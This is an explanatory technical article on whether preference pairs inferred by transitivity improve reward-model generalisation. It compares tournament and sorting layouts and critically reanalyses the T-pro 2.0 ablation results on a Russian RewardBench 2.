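# Transitive preference pairs in reward-model training: do inferred comparisons improve generalisation to unseen instructions?

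## What is a transitive preference pair?

A transitive preference pair is a training example that ranks one response above another by inference from other comparisons, without a direct comparison of the two. If a judge preferred response A to response B, and B to C, a dataset builder can infer that A ranks above C. Such pairs are used to train reward models, which score the output of language models. Inferring pairs is attractive because it takes almost no money or computing time, while direct comparisons require one or the other. There is some evidence that inferred pairs help. *T-pro 2.0* (Gen-T Team, 2025), a report on a Russian language model, found that a reward model trained without them scored lower on a benchmark of new prompts.

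### Reward models and their data

A reward model takes a prompt (an instruction or a question) and one response to it, and returns a single number, which should be higher for better responses. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a score.

The most obvious use of the score is to rank responses. An engineer samples several responses to one prompt, scores them all and keeps the best. The T-pro team did this with eight candidates per prompt when it assembled training data. It also used the scores to discard the lowest-scoring tenth of each source dataset. The other main use is reinforcement learning, in which a language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards those that score well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's InstructGPT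 models this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Scoring mistakes are harmful here because the algorithm pushes the language model towards overrated responses as readily as towards good ones.

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good response, so reward models learn from examples of preference. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on training language models, gives a typical one. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other vaguely mentions how light interacts with the atmosphere. The judge, who may be a person or another language model, picks the first. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form one record. A preference dataset is a collection of such records,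 often many thousands.

The "chosen" response in a preference pair is the one judged better than the other. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses may be wrong, and that a reward model can still learn from the pair if the label is correct.

A direct pair is two responses that a judge actually compared. Direct pairs are expensive when people do the judging; Lambert says a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. They can also be noisy, which the three-field record doesn't show. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five annotators judge most pairs. It discarded 10% of the tasks because annotators disagreed too much, dropped the 22% of samples whose averaged preference rounded to zero, and ended up with 7,118 pairs.

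### From comparisons to scores

To get from pairs to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of A, and the S-shaped curve on the right is the logistic function. The score of the preferred response minus the score of the other is the margin. The training loss for one pair is

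loss = log(1 + exp(−margin))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the judge's actual choice.

Suppose a reward model scores the Rayleigh-scattering response 2.0 and the vague one 0.5. The margin is 1.5, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first is 82%, and the loss is 0.20. Equal scores would give a 50% chance and a loss of 0.69. Swapping the scores would give a margin of −1.5 and a loss of 1.70. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, mostly by turning negative margins positive and widening small positive ones. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the loss, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

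*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed true score, which each annotator perceives with some personal bias. The difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. These assumptions treat quality as a single scale and disagreement between annotators as noise around it. This is a strong assumption, and it makes chaining comparisons look safe.

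### Transitivity and closure

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. For example, "taller than" is transitive, but "has beaten at tennis" is not.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy several axioms, one of which is transitivity. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert notes that reward modelling relies on this result even though real preferences can be intransitive when the choices are complex. A judge may well prefer A over B, B over C and C over A, a preference cycle that no ranking can satisfy. For now, suppose the judge's labels contain no such cycles.

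Take one prompt, four responses and three direct labels: A over B, B over C, C over D. Three more pairs follow:

- A over C, from A over B and B over C
- B over D, from B over C and C over D
- A over D, from A over C and C over D

The judge made three comparisons, and the dataset now holds all six pairs that four responses can form. The direct pairs and all the pairs that follow from them by chaining make up the transitive closure.

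If the direct labels are A over B, B over C, and C over D, a script that joins pairs sharing a response infers A over C and B over D on its first pass. A second pass, which includes those inferred pairs, adds A over D. A third pass adds nothing, which shows that the set has reached its transitive closure. After that, new inferred pairs can come only from new direct comparisons.

Transitivity can produce a new preference pair only if some response won one comparison and lost another. If the judge compares A with B and C with D, nothing follows about A and C. If A beats B, C and D in three separate comparisons, nothing follows about the order of the other three. The most common kind of preference dataset has no response that both won and lost. Wang and colleagues, for example, collected two responses per prompt. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists 118,263 conversations and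 the same number of pairs for the older Anthropic Helpful dataset. Sun and colleagues treat this as the normal case, where N responses give N/2 comparisons and each response is compared once. No pairs can be inferred from such a dataset unless someone first collects more responses to the same prompts.

Ties are not reliably transitive. A judge may be unable to separate A from B, or B from C, yet still prefer A to C, because small differences add up. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), crowd workers compared documents for twelve search queries. In the pooled judgements, strict preferences were transitive in 96% of triples on average, but ties in only 32%. It is therefore sensible to infer new pairs from strict preferences but not from ties. *Beyond Pairs* (2026), which trains a language model directly on a graph of the preferences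 among several responses to a prompt, similarly allows links only between responses at different preference levels.

### Three sources of pairs

An inferred pair looks the same as a direct one when both are stored as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. So do pairs that dataset builders derive from rankings or ratings. These kinds of pairs differ in what the judge looked at, so an experiment on one is only indirect evidence about another.

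Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine responses at once, then split each ranking into all its pairs: 6 pairs for four responses, 36 for nine. The result has the same structure as a transitive closure, and pairs from one strict ranking cannot contradict each other. But the labeller saw all the responses while ranking them, so "A over D" comes from someone who had read both. The pairs are still far from independent. When the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

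The T-pro team inferred pairs from separate comparisons in knockout tournaments, where the loser of each comparison drops out. A language model judged two responses at a time, in both orders, and the team discarded pairs where the order changed the verdict. If A beat B in the final, the team also recorded A as better than every response B had beaten in earlier rounds, although the judge had never compared A with those responses. Only pairs like these are inferred in the strict sense, and their labels depend on the separate verdicts being consistent with each other.

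Preference pairs can be derived from ratings, and those derived from a single overall score are always transitive because numerical order is transitive. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score four responses to each of 63,967 instructions, from 1 to 5 on each of four aspects of quality, and obtained 340,025 pairs. Four responses form six pairs, so the maximum was about 384,000, and ties presumably account for the difference. Pairs derived from ratings lose small differences between responses. Wang and colleagues had annotators both rate and compare the same responses. Preferences correlated closely with differences in helpfulness ratings (0.90), but where two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, the same team found pairs converted from ratings "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley–Terry models.

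The distinction between ratings and rankings is not perfectly sharp. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated all four responses to each instruction in one request, partly to keep its standards consistent, so those ratings are somewhat more like a ranking than scores from four separate requests would be.

### What "unseen instructions" means

Inferred pairs are claimed to help a reward model generalise to unseen instructions, meaning prompts that are not in its training data. This is straightforward to measure with new prompts whose responses have been independently ranked, by counting how often the reward model gives the better response the higher score.

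*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that the T-pro team translated into Russian for its test. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes only if it scores the correct one highest, so random guessing would score 25% on average. The sixth area covers questions with several right answers and has its own scoring rule. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users of AI models. Malik and colleagues also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations, but this cannot rule out overlap with a particular reward model's training data, which whoever trains the model has to check.

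In one stricter version, Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so the test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to training. This guards against test prompts that reword something the same person had asked before.

Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with a public chatbot leaderboard that used the Bradley–Terry model to rank 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. The leaderboard needed good scores only for those 130 models, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared with anything. Knowing the complete order of A, B, C and D is therefore of little use in itself, because the reward model will not have to score those four again. The extra pairs are useful only if training on them improves how the model scores responses to other prompts, which is why generalisation is the right thing to measure.

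It is unclear whether inferred pairs improve generalisation to unseen instructions. A reward model that scores A above B and B above C already scores A above C, so training on the inferred pair may add little. The inferred label requires no further annotation, but no judge has compared A and C directly, and one wrong label in the chain can make the inferred label wrong too.

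## How many extra pairs does transitivity give, and which ones?

Seven comparisons can yield anywhere from no inferred pairs to 21, depending on which responses the judge compares. They yield none if each response appears in only one comparison. They yield 21 if the judge happens to compare eight responses in order of quality, the best against the second best, the second against the third and so on. Nobody knows that order in advance, so practical layouts fall somewhere in between. These counts assume for now that the judge never declares a tie or contradicts an earlier verdict, which keeps the counting simple.

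### Datasets with nothing to infer

Transitivity adds no pairs to the most common kind of preference dataset, which has only one pair of responses per prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a recent example, in which two different models answered each prompt and three to five people judged each pair. The extra annotators make a label more trustworthy, but inferring a new pair would require a third response to the same prompt.

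Transitivity adds no pairs to a dataset in which judges have already compared every pair of responses to each prompt. *TaP* (2025), a method of generating preference data automatically, had language models judge every pair of the responses selected for a prompt. That takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n responses, or 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. Because this was expensive, the developers used GPT-4 as a judge only on prompts that GPT-4 had written.

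Transitivity is useful between these extremes, when comparisons link several responses to one prompt but leave many pairs unjudged.

### The knockout tournament

The T-pro team used a knockout layout. If there are eight responses, A to H, and the first-named response wins each match, the direct and inferred pairs build up as follows.

| Round | Direct pairs | Inferred pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
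| 1 | A over B, C over D, E over F, G over H | none | 4 |
| 2 | A over C, E over G | A over D, E over H | 4 |
| 3 | A over E | A over F, A over G, A over H | 4 |

The judge makes 7 comparisons, and transitivity adds 5 inferred pairs, so the dataset has 12 of the 28 possible pairs. Four of the inferred pairs each follow from two direct comparisons. The fifth, A over H, follows from three: A over E, E over G, and G over H. The order within the other 16 pairs remains unknown. For example, C and E both lost to A, and the results don't show which of them is better.

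The addition of four pairs in each round follows a general rule. *T-pro 2.0* gives the total for n responses as (n/2)·log2(n). To prove this, let n be a power of two, so that no response advances to the next round without a comparison.

1. At the start of any round, each surviving response heads a group of some size g, made up of itself and the g − 1 responses that the results so far place below it. In round 1, g is 1.
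2. When two survivors meet, the winner moves above the loser and above everything in the loser's group. That makes g new pairs.
3. The match creates no other pairs. Any new chain has to pass through the winner, and nothing ranks above the winner yet, because it has not lost.
4. A round has n/(2g) matches, each adding g pairs, so it adds n/2 pairs whatever the value of g.
5. Each round halves the number of survivors, so there are log2(n) rounds, and the total is (n/2)·log2(n).

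A knockout among n responses produces n − 1 direct pairs, because each match eliminates one response until only the winner remains. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses a knockout to pick the best of several solutions to a problem, calls this the most compute-efficient tournament format. The number of inferred pairs is (n/2)·log2(n) − (n − 1). For n = 16, each of the four rounds adds 8 pairs, giving 32 of the 120 possible pairs, 15 direct and 17 inferred. Doubling the bracket from 8 to 16 responses raises the yield from 1.7 to 2.1 pairs per comparison, but lowers the share of all possible pairs from 43% to 27%.

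In practice, these totals are upper limits. The T-pro team discarded matches in which the verdict depended on the order of presentation, and losing one match can break several chains. In the example above, losing the final removes A over E and the three inferred pairs that rely on it, a third of the dataset, while losing the match between A and B removes only one pair.

### Adding one item at a time

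The other well-studied layouts come from robotics and simulated control, where judges compare short segments of behaviour, such as a few seconds of a simulated robot walking. There are no prompts, so a judge can compare any two segments.

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes two such layouts under the name SeqRank. It also defines feedback efficiency as the number of training pairs, direct and inferred, per comparison made, which is 1 for separate pairs.

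In the simpler SeqRank layout, the judge compares each new segment with the one just before it. One illustration has ten segments whose true rewards, in order of arrival, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. The judge compares 2 with 5, then 5 with 1, and so on, making nine comparisons. Inferred pairs appear only where the rewards keep rising or keep falling. The falling run 8, 6, 4, 3 gives three inferred pairs (8 over 4, 8 over 3 and 6 over 3), and the rising run 3, 7, 9, 10 gives three more, for a total of 15 pairs from nine comparisons.

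On average the yield is a little lower. Three random segments in a row form a rising or falling run a third of the time, four in a row a twelfth of the time, and longer runs are rarer still. Hwang and colleagues put the long-run feedback efficiency at 1/(e − 2), about 1.392. The exact value seems to be slightly higher. Adding up the chances of runs of every length gives

1 + 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/60 + … = 2(e − 2) ≈ 1.437

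The discrepancy comes from their recurrence, which treats the segments after each turning point as a fresh random sequence, even though the segment at the turn is by definition a local high or low. For four segments, the recurrence gives 3.72 pairs, while listing all 24 orders gives 3.75. The error is too small to affect any practical choice.

The second SeqRank layout compares each new segment with the best one so far. If the new segment loses, the dataset gains one pair. If it wins, it ranks above every earlier segment, and the dataset gains a pair for each of them. With the same ten segments, 8 adds three pairs when it arrives, 9 adds eight and 10 adds nine. The total is 26 pairs, again from nine comparisons.

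That example is lucky, because the two best segments arrive last. In general the m-th segment has a 1/m chance of being the best yet, which would add m − 1 pairs, and otherwise adds one. The expected gain is therefore

(1/m)(m − 1) + (1 − 1/m) = 2 − 2/m

Summing this from the second segment to the M-th gives 2(M − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)), the formula Hwang and colleagues prove. Feedback efficiency approaches 2 as M grows. In the worst case, where the best segment comes first, no extra pairs can be inferred. A knockout, however, gives the same number of pairs whichever segment wins.

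With eight items and seven comparisons, the best-so-far layout gives 10.6 pairs on average and the knockout gives 12. OpenDSA, an online computer science textbook, explains that a comparison gives the most information when both competitors are already known to beat the same number of others. When the leader of a group of a items meets the leader of a group of b, and every item is equally likely to be the best, the expected number of new pairs is 2ab/(a + b). This is 4 for two groups of four, but only 1.75 for a group of seven and a single new item. The knockout gives more pairs because it always matches groups of equal size, which best-so-far almost never does.

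### Sorting the whole list

The layouts so far leave much of the order unknown. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) instead sort everything in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, LiRE, keeps a ranked list and inserts each new segment by binary search:

1. Compare the new segment with the one in the middle of the list.
2. If it wins, discard the lower half of the list as possible positions; if it loses, discard the upper half.
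3. Repeat with the middle of what remains until only one position is left.

Placing an eighth segment in a ranked list of seven takes three comparisons and settles its order against all seven. Each insertion takes about log2(M) comparisons when the list has M segments, so building a full list takes on the order of M·log(M). The finished list gives the order of all M(M − 1)/2 pairs. Feedback efficiency, the number of pairs per comparison, therefore grows in proportion to M/log(M), without the ceiling of 2.

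The number of pairs per comparison grows slowly at first. Eight items take 15.6 comparisons on average and give 28 pairs, or 1.8 per comparison, which is only slightly more than a knockout gives. Sixteen items take about 45 comparisons and give 120 pairs, or 2.7 per comparison.

But Choi and colleagues measured a feedback efficiency of 11.3 in their experiments, with lists capped at 100 comparisons each. Ties account for most of the difference. Without ties, 100 comparisons would sort about 28 segments into 378 pairs, fewer than four per comparison. LiRE lets the judge call two segments equal, then puts them at the same level and stops searching. The lists averaged about 47 segments on only nine levels, so each insertion took few comparisons. Ties probably also explain why SeqRank's compare-with-the-last layout scored 2.2 in the same experiments instead of about 1.4.

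This extra yield depends on LiRE's poorly supported assumption that ties are transitive. The judge in these simulations was a script that declared a tie when two segments' true rewards differed by less than a threshold, 12.5 by default. Given segments worth 0, 10 and 20, the script would tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but prefer the third to the first. The crowd workers' ties on search results were mostly intransitive too. A builder who wants reliable inferred pairs should expect a yield closer to the figures without ties.

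Sorting is also hard to speed up with more judges because each comparison in a binary search depends on the result of the previous one, a limitation that Choi and colleagues acknowledge. In a knockout, all the matches in a round can run at once, so eight responses need only three successive rounds.

### The price in distinct items

More pairs per comparison generally means fewer distinct items per comparison, which Choi and colleagues call lower sample diversity. Separate pairs have the highest possible diversity because every comparison uses two new items. Both SeqRank layouts use N + 1 segments for N comparisons, so their sample diversity is close to 1. LiRE's was 0.47 in the experiments. It falls as the list grows, so the team capped the length of each list and started new ones.

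*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several tournament formats for ranking an AI agent's attempts during training. In one of them, the judge compares every attempt with a single anchor. If k attempts beat the anchor and m lose to it, each of the k ranks above each of the m, which gives k × m inferred pairs. This number depends on where the anchor ranks. If the anchor is the best or worst attempt, there are no inferred pairs. An anchor chosen at random from eight attempts gives seven on average.

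The next table compares the layouts for eight items that arrive in random order, with no ties. It gives the average where the yield or the number of comparisons depends on chance.

| Layout | Comparisons | Pairs, direct and inferred | Feedback efficiency | Sample diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Each item with the last | 7 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Each item with the best so far | 7 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
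| Knockout tournament | 7 | 12 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Every item with one random anchor | 7 | 14 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Insertion into a sorted list | 15.6 | 28 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Every pair | 28 | 28 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The anchor layout has the highest feedback efficiency in the table, and its lead grows with the number of items. But every inferred pair ranks an item better than the anchor above an item worse than it, so two items on the same side of the anchor stay unordered. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a loss of resolution. On their travel-planning benchmark, agents trained with anchor-based rankings beat a reference system 27.8% of the time, against 32.9% for agents trained with rankings from every pair. They trained agents directly on the rankings, using the judge's scores as well as its verdicts, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models, but it is still a good reason not to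 choose a layout by feedback efficiency alone.

For language models, a knockout reduces the number of prompts as well as sample diversity. Preferences can't be chained across prompts, so all eight responses in a knockout must answer the same one. The same seven comparisons could have covered seven prompts with one pair each, so the knockout adds five inferred pairs but covers six fewer prompts.

### What the inferred pairs look like

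A few responses are preferred in most of the inferred pairs, so these pairs are not a random sample of those the judge skipped. In the eight-response bracket, the champion A is preferred in 7 of the 12 judged and inferred pairs, the losing finalist E in 3, and C and G in 1 each. The four first-round losers are never preferred. The imbalance is greater among the five inferred pairs, where A is preferred in four and E in one. With sixteen responses, the champion is preferred in 11 of the 17 inferred pairs.

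A good response could therefore appear in the training data only as a rejected one. If the draw is random, the second-best of eight responses has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in round 1, and it then appears in the data once, as the rejected response. That label is correct, but the dataset contains no evidence that the response was better than the other six. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* reports that the early exit of strong candidates is rarely a concern in practice, but its method needs only a good winner, while a preference dataset also depends on what happens to the losers.

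Inferred pairs also tend to span wider gaps in quality. If A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. In an eight-response knockout with a random draw and a consistent judge, direct pairs are 2.6 ranks apart on average and inferred pairs 4.8. A pair picked at random would average 3.0. The direct pairs get closer as the tournament goes on, from an average of 3.0 ranks apart in the first round to 1.6 in the final, but the inferred pairs average 4.8 in both round 2 and the final.

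Whichever pairs are chosen for direct comparison, transitivity can't give the order of two responses that are adjacent in the true ranking. No response lies between them to form a chain, so the judge has to compare them directly, even in a complete sort. Adjacent responses are the hardest to tell apart, so the pairs that can be inferred are the easier ones.

The T-pro team built its brackets by model category, so that small models met models of similar size and reasoning models met each other. It wanted close contests because it thought the reward model would learn little from a large model's obvious win over a small one. But inferring pairs from chains of results brings back some of those wide gaps in quality, though grouping the models keeps them narrower than they would otherwise be.

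The wider score gaps of inferred pairs may not be a defect. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) find that the number of comparisons the Bradley–Terry model needs depends on the size of the score gaps and how well the comparisons connect the items. Larger gaps make scores easier to learn. Inferred pairs also add links, though only between responses that a chain had already joined. But the analysis assumes that comparisons are drawn independently, and inferred pairs are not.

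Hwang and colleagues account for this dependence. Their upper limit on the reward model's error on new pairs falls as the number of training pairs grows, but rises as each pair depends on more of the others. For the best-so-far layout, the two effects roughly cancel, so the limit falls at the same rate over successive training rounds as it does for separate pairs, despite the doubled feedback efficiency. The extra pairs could still help in practice, because this is only an upper limit, but the proof doesn't justify counting each one as a fresh comparison.

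## What happened when T-pro 2.0 removed its inferred pairs?

The T-pro team's reward model averaged 53.3% on a Russian version of RewardBench 2 when trained without inferred pairs, and 58.7% with them. *T-pro 2.0* takes this as a sign that inferred pairs improve generalisation to unseen instructions. The gain is probably real, but about half of it comes from one of the benchmark's five subsets, where the model without inferred pairs scored little better than chance. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the inferred pairs themselves rather than from training on more pairs.

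### The pipeline

Both the direct and the inferred training pairs came from the team's knockout tournaments. For each instruction, the team drew the competing models at random from a pool, and a language model outside the tournament judged every match in both orders. The team trained reward models on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The final reward model started from Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, but the experiment on inferred pairs used the smaller Qwen3-8B.

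The team tried five prompts for the judge on the translated benchmark. The judge picked the correct response between 63.7% and 77.6% of the time, depending on the prompt. That 13.9-point spread is much larger than the 5.4 points that inferred pairs added to the reward model.

### The benchmark

In RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, the wrong responses differ by subset, as Malik and colleagues explain:

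- **Factuality (475 prompts):** they contain factual errors, often subtle ones deep in the text.
- **Focus (495):** they answer a slightly different question.
- **Maths (183):** they reach the wrong answer.
- **Precise instruction following (160):** they break an explicit constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u".
- **Safety (450):** they comply with a request that the correct response declines.

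Focus is the most important subset here. Malik and colleagues built it by having a language model alter each prompt slightly, which produced fluent but off-topic responses. One prompt is a request for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong responses instead discuss its effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion. The team checked this method by hand but did not check every example.

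The sixth subset, Ties, has 102 prompts, each with several right answers. The T-pro results leave it out, as do those in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a paper on guiding language-model judges. That leaves 1,763 prompts. The T-pro average weights the five remaining subsets equally.

Translation probably changed the difficulty of the test. A ban on the letter "u", for instance, has no obvious Russian equivalent, and *T-pro 2.0* doesn't describe how the team handled such cases. Of the three public reward models with scores in both languages, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B falls from about 85% in English to 69% in Russian over the same five subsets, while the other two lose about 4 points each. Scores on the Russian version are therefore best compared only with each other.

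### The results

The table gives the team's scores for the two 8B reward models. The standard errors are estimates that assume the translation kept every prompt.

| Subset | Without inferred pairs | With inferred pairs | Gain (points) | Standard error of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 46.7% | 50.5% | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Focus | 32.4% | 45.3% | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Maths | 68.8% | 70.4% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
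| Precise instruction following | 35.0% | 41.3% | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Safety | 84.0% | 86.0% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Average | 53.3% | 58.7% | 5.4 | 1.8 |

The standard error shows roughly how much a gain could vary by luck because the benchmark has a limited number of prompts. For scores p and q on n prompts, treated as independent, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

For Focus, the standard error of the difference is √(0.324 × 0.676/495 + 0.453 × 0.547/495) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. A gain of less than about two standard errors could easily be luck.

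Only the Focus gain is large by this measure, at about four standard errors. The maths gain is three extra correct answers out of 183. Focus accounts for 2.6 points of the 5.4-point average gain, and would account for about 60% of the gain if every prompt counted equally. Without Focus, the average gain is 3.4 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

These standard errors are probably somewhat too large, because both models answered the same prompts. Prompts that both got right, or both got wrong, add no noise to the difference. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the factuality prompts, for example, the standard error there would fall from 3.2 points to about 2.0, and the gain would be close to two standard errors. Calculating the exact figure would require the results for each prompt, which the team hasn't published.

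*T-pro 2.0* emphasises that all five subsets got worse without inferred pairs. But the scores all come from the same two training runs, so one lucky run could raise all five. All five are therefore more likely to move in the predicted direction by chance than the 1 in 32 expected if each were independent and equally likely to rise or fall.

The team reported no repeat runs, so the effect of luck in training is unknown. Malik and colleagues' results give a rough idea, because they include two pairs of reward models in which both models had the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1 on the English benchmark, and the other scored 72.9 and 71.9. If the T-pro runs varied by a similar amount, luck would not explain a gain of 5.4 points. It could still explain some of the smaller gains on single subsets, where scores usually vary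 more than the average.

### The judge's length bias

*T-pro 2.0* reports identical scores, to the third decimal place, for the model without inferred pairs and for one of the models in its comparison of judges. The latter is an 8B reward model trained on labels from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large language model. Most likely, one reward model served as the baseline for both experiments. If so, the experiment on inferred pairs used Qwen3-235B-A22B as its judge, and the judge comparison did not use inferred pairs.

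The other judge was DeepSeek-V3. The next table shows the three 8B models and the final 32B model.

| Reward model | Factuality | Focus | Maths | Precise instruction following | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Qwen judge, no inferred pairs | 46.7% | 32.4% | 68.8% | 35.0% | 84.0% | 53.3% |
| 8B, Qwen judge, inferred pairs | 50.5% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 41.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| 8B, DeepSeek judge, presumably no inferred pairs | 47.8% | 75.6% | 59.8% | 34.1% | 73.6% | 58.1% |
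| Final 32B model | 66% | 87% | 62% | 42% | 89% | 69% |

Changing the judge raised the average by 4.8 points, almost as much as adding inferred pairs did. On Focus, it changed the score by 43 points, more than three times the gain from inferred pairs.

The baseline's Focus score of 32.4% is very low for a model of its size. Malik and colleagues list the best run for each combination of base model and training data, and every 7B or 8B model in that list scored above 71% on the English version. Translation can't be the main problem, because the DeepSeek-labelled model scored 75.6% on the same Russian prompts. The Qwen judge's labels seem to be at fault.

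Length bias is one likely cause of the Focus score. *T-pro 2.0* reports that Qwen3-235B consistently preferred longer responses regardless of their content, though it doesn't say how strong the effect was. A reward model that always picked the longest of four responses would score about 25% on Focus if length were unrelated to being on topic. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't remove this bias, because the longer response wins both times. *T-pro 2.0* doesn't link the length bias to the Focus score, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

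If the explanation is right, much of the main reported gain came from partly correcting a fault in the baseline. The inferred pairs closed about 30% of the gap in Focus between the Qwen-labelled and DeepSeek-labelled models. A team that started with a better judge might see a smaller gain, because there would be less to correct.

But it is hard to see why inferred pairs would reduce a length bias. Pairs inferred from biased verdicts tend to repeat the bias, and the tournament winner, which is the preferred response in most inferred pairs, would often be long. Either length was not the main problem, or something else that changed with the pairs improved the score.

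The other four subsets are more relevant to a team with a good judge. Without inferred pairs, the Qwen labels averaged 59% on these subsets, against 54% for the DeepSeek labels. Adding inferred pairs raised the Qwen average to 62%, but this part of the gain could most easily be luck.

### More pairs or more training?

Removing inferred pairs also makes the dataset smaller. A complete tournament of eight responses gives 7 direct pairs and 5 inferred ones, so including the inferred pairs increases the training data by 71%. With sixteen responses, it more than doubles the data. *T-pro 2.0* doesn't give the size of its tournaments, the number of pairs or the training settings for the reward model. If both models made the same number of passes through their data, the one with inferred pairs also received many more parameter updates.

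Extra updates alone can produce a similar pattern of gains. Malik and colleagues trained reward models for one, two and three passes through the same data. In one configuration, which started from the 8B model Tulu 3 SFT, the second pass changed the scores as follows:

| Subset | Second pass through the same data (points) | Adding inferred pairs in T-pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | +4.0 | +3.8 |
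| Focus | +11.5 | +12.9 |
| Maths | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Precise instruction following | −1.9 | +6.3 |
| Safety | +2.4 | +2.0 |

The second pass added no new pairs, yet it raised the Focus score almost as much as the inferred pairs did. Precise instruction following is the main exception, but the T-pro gain there is only ten prompts.

This was the closest match among five configurations, and more training didn't always help. For a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B, the second pass raised Focus by 12.8 points but lowered the other four subsets by 4 to 10 points each. At the highest learning rate, Focus fell slightly. Inferred pairs improved everything at once in the T-pro experiment, which extra training doesn't reliably do. But Focus can easily move by a dozen points for reasons unrelated to transitivity.

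Focus scores are also sensitive to the choice of training data. The same Tulu base model scored 71.3% on Focus after training on one preference dataset and 93.7% after training on another, while its maths scores differed by less than two points. Focus scores are therefore poor evidence about inferred pairs in general.

The number of updates can matter more than the structure of the comparisons in other settings too. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to correct learned models of simulated environments, varied how many candidates it compared at once while keeping the total at 10,000 labels. Comparing two at a time allowed 156 updates and comparing eight allowed 22, and the loss of updates outweighed the benefit of the richer comparisons.

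*T-pro 2.0* does not report a control that separates the two explanations. A simple one would be to repeat direct pairs at random until the dataset without inferred pairs is as large as the one with them, then train a model on each for the same number of updates. If the model trained with inferred pairs still did better, the gain would have to come from what those pairs contain.

### Does the result carry over to the final model?

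The team ran the experiment only on the 8B model, and the final 32B model seems to differ in more than size. The 32B model scored 62% on maths, below both Qwen-labelled 8B models, but 87% on Focus, so its strengths look more like those of the model trained on DeepSeek's labels. *T-pro 2.0* doesn't name the judge for the final dataset, but the team may have used DeepSeek for much of the labelling, perhaps alongside Qwen, since it found that DeepSeek judged chat better and Qwen judged maths and code better. If the judge was mostly DeepSeek, the final model never had the weakness on Focus that inferred pairs partly repaired in the 8B model.

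The final model's clearest success was on a test using a Russian version of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a fixed opponent. The team had another language model write eight responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best and worst. The T-pro model's best picks won 92.7% of the time and its worst picks 70.5%, a gap of 22.2 points. The runner-up, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had a gap of 14.7 points. But on the translated RewardBench 2, the T-pro model scored about the same as its competitors, which ranged from 66% to 70%.

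The T-pro team didn't repeat this selection test without inferred pairs, though the comparison would have been useful. Inferred pairs tend to span wider gaps in quality, so they might help a reward model separate the best responses from the worst. That ability was important because the team later trained its language model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of sixteen responses to each prompt.

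The RewardBench 2 result is only a partial substitute. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the average score on the English benchmark and performance when picking the best of sixteen responses, so an average gain of five points would usually be a good sign. But factuality scores predicted this performance best, while Focus scores predicted it less well than most other subsets did. A gain on factuality would therefore be more encouraging than the same gain on Focus, and the T-pro experiment found a factuality gain of only 3.8 points.

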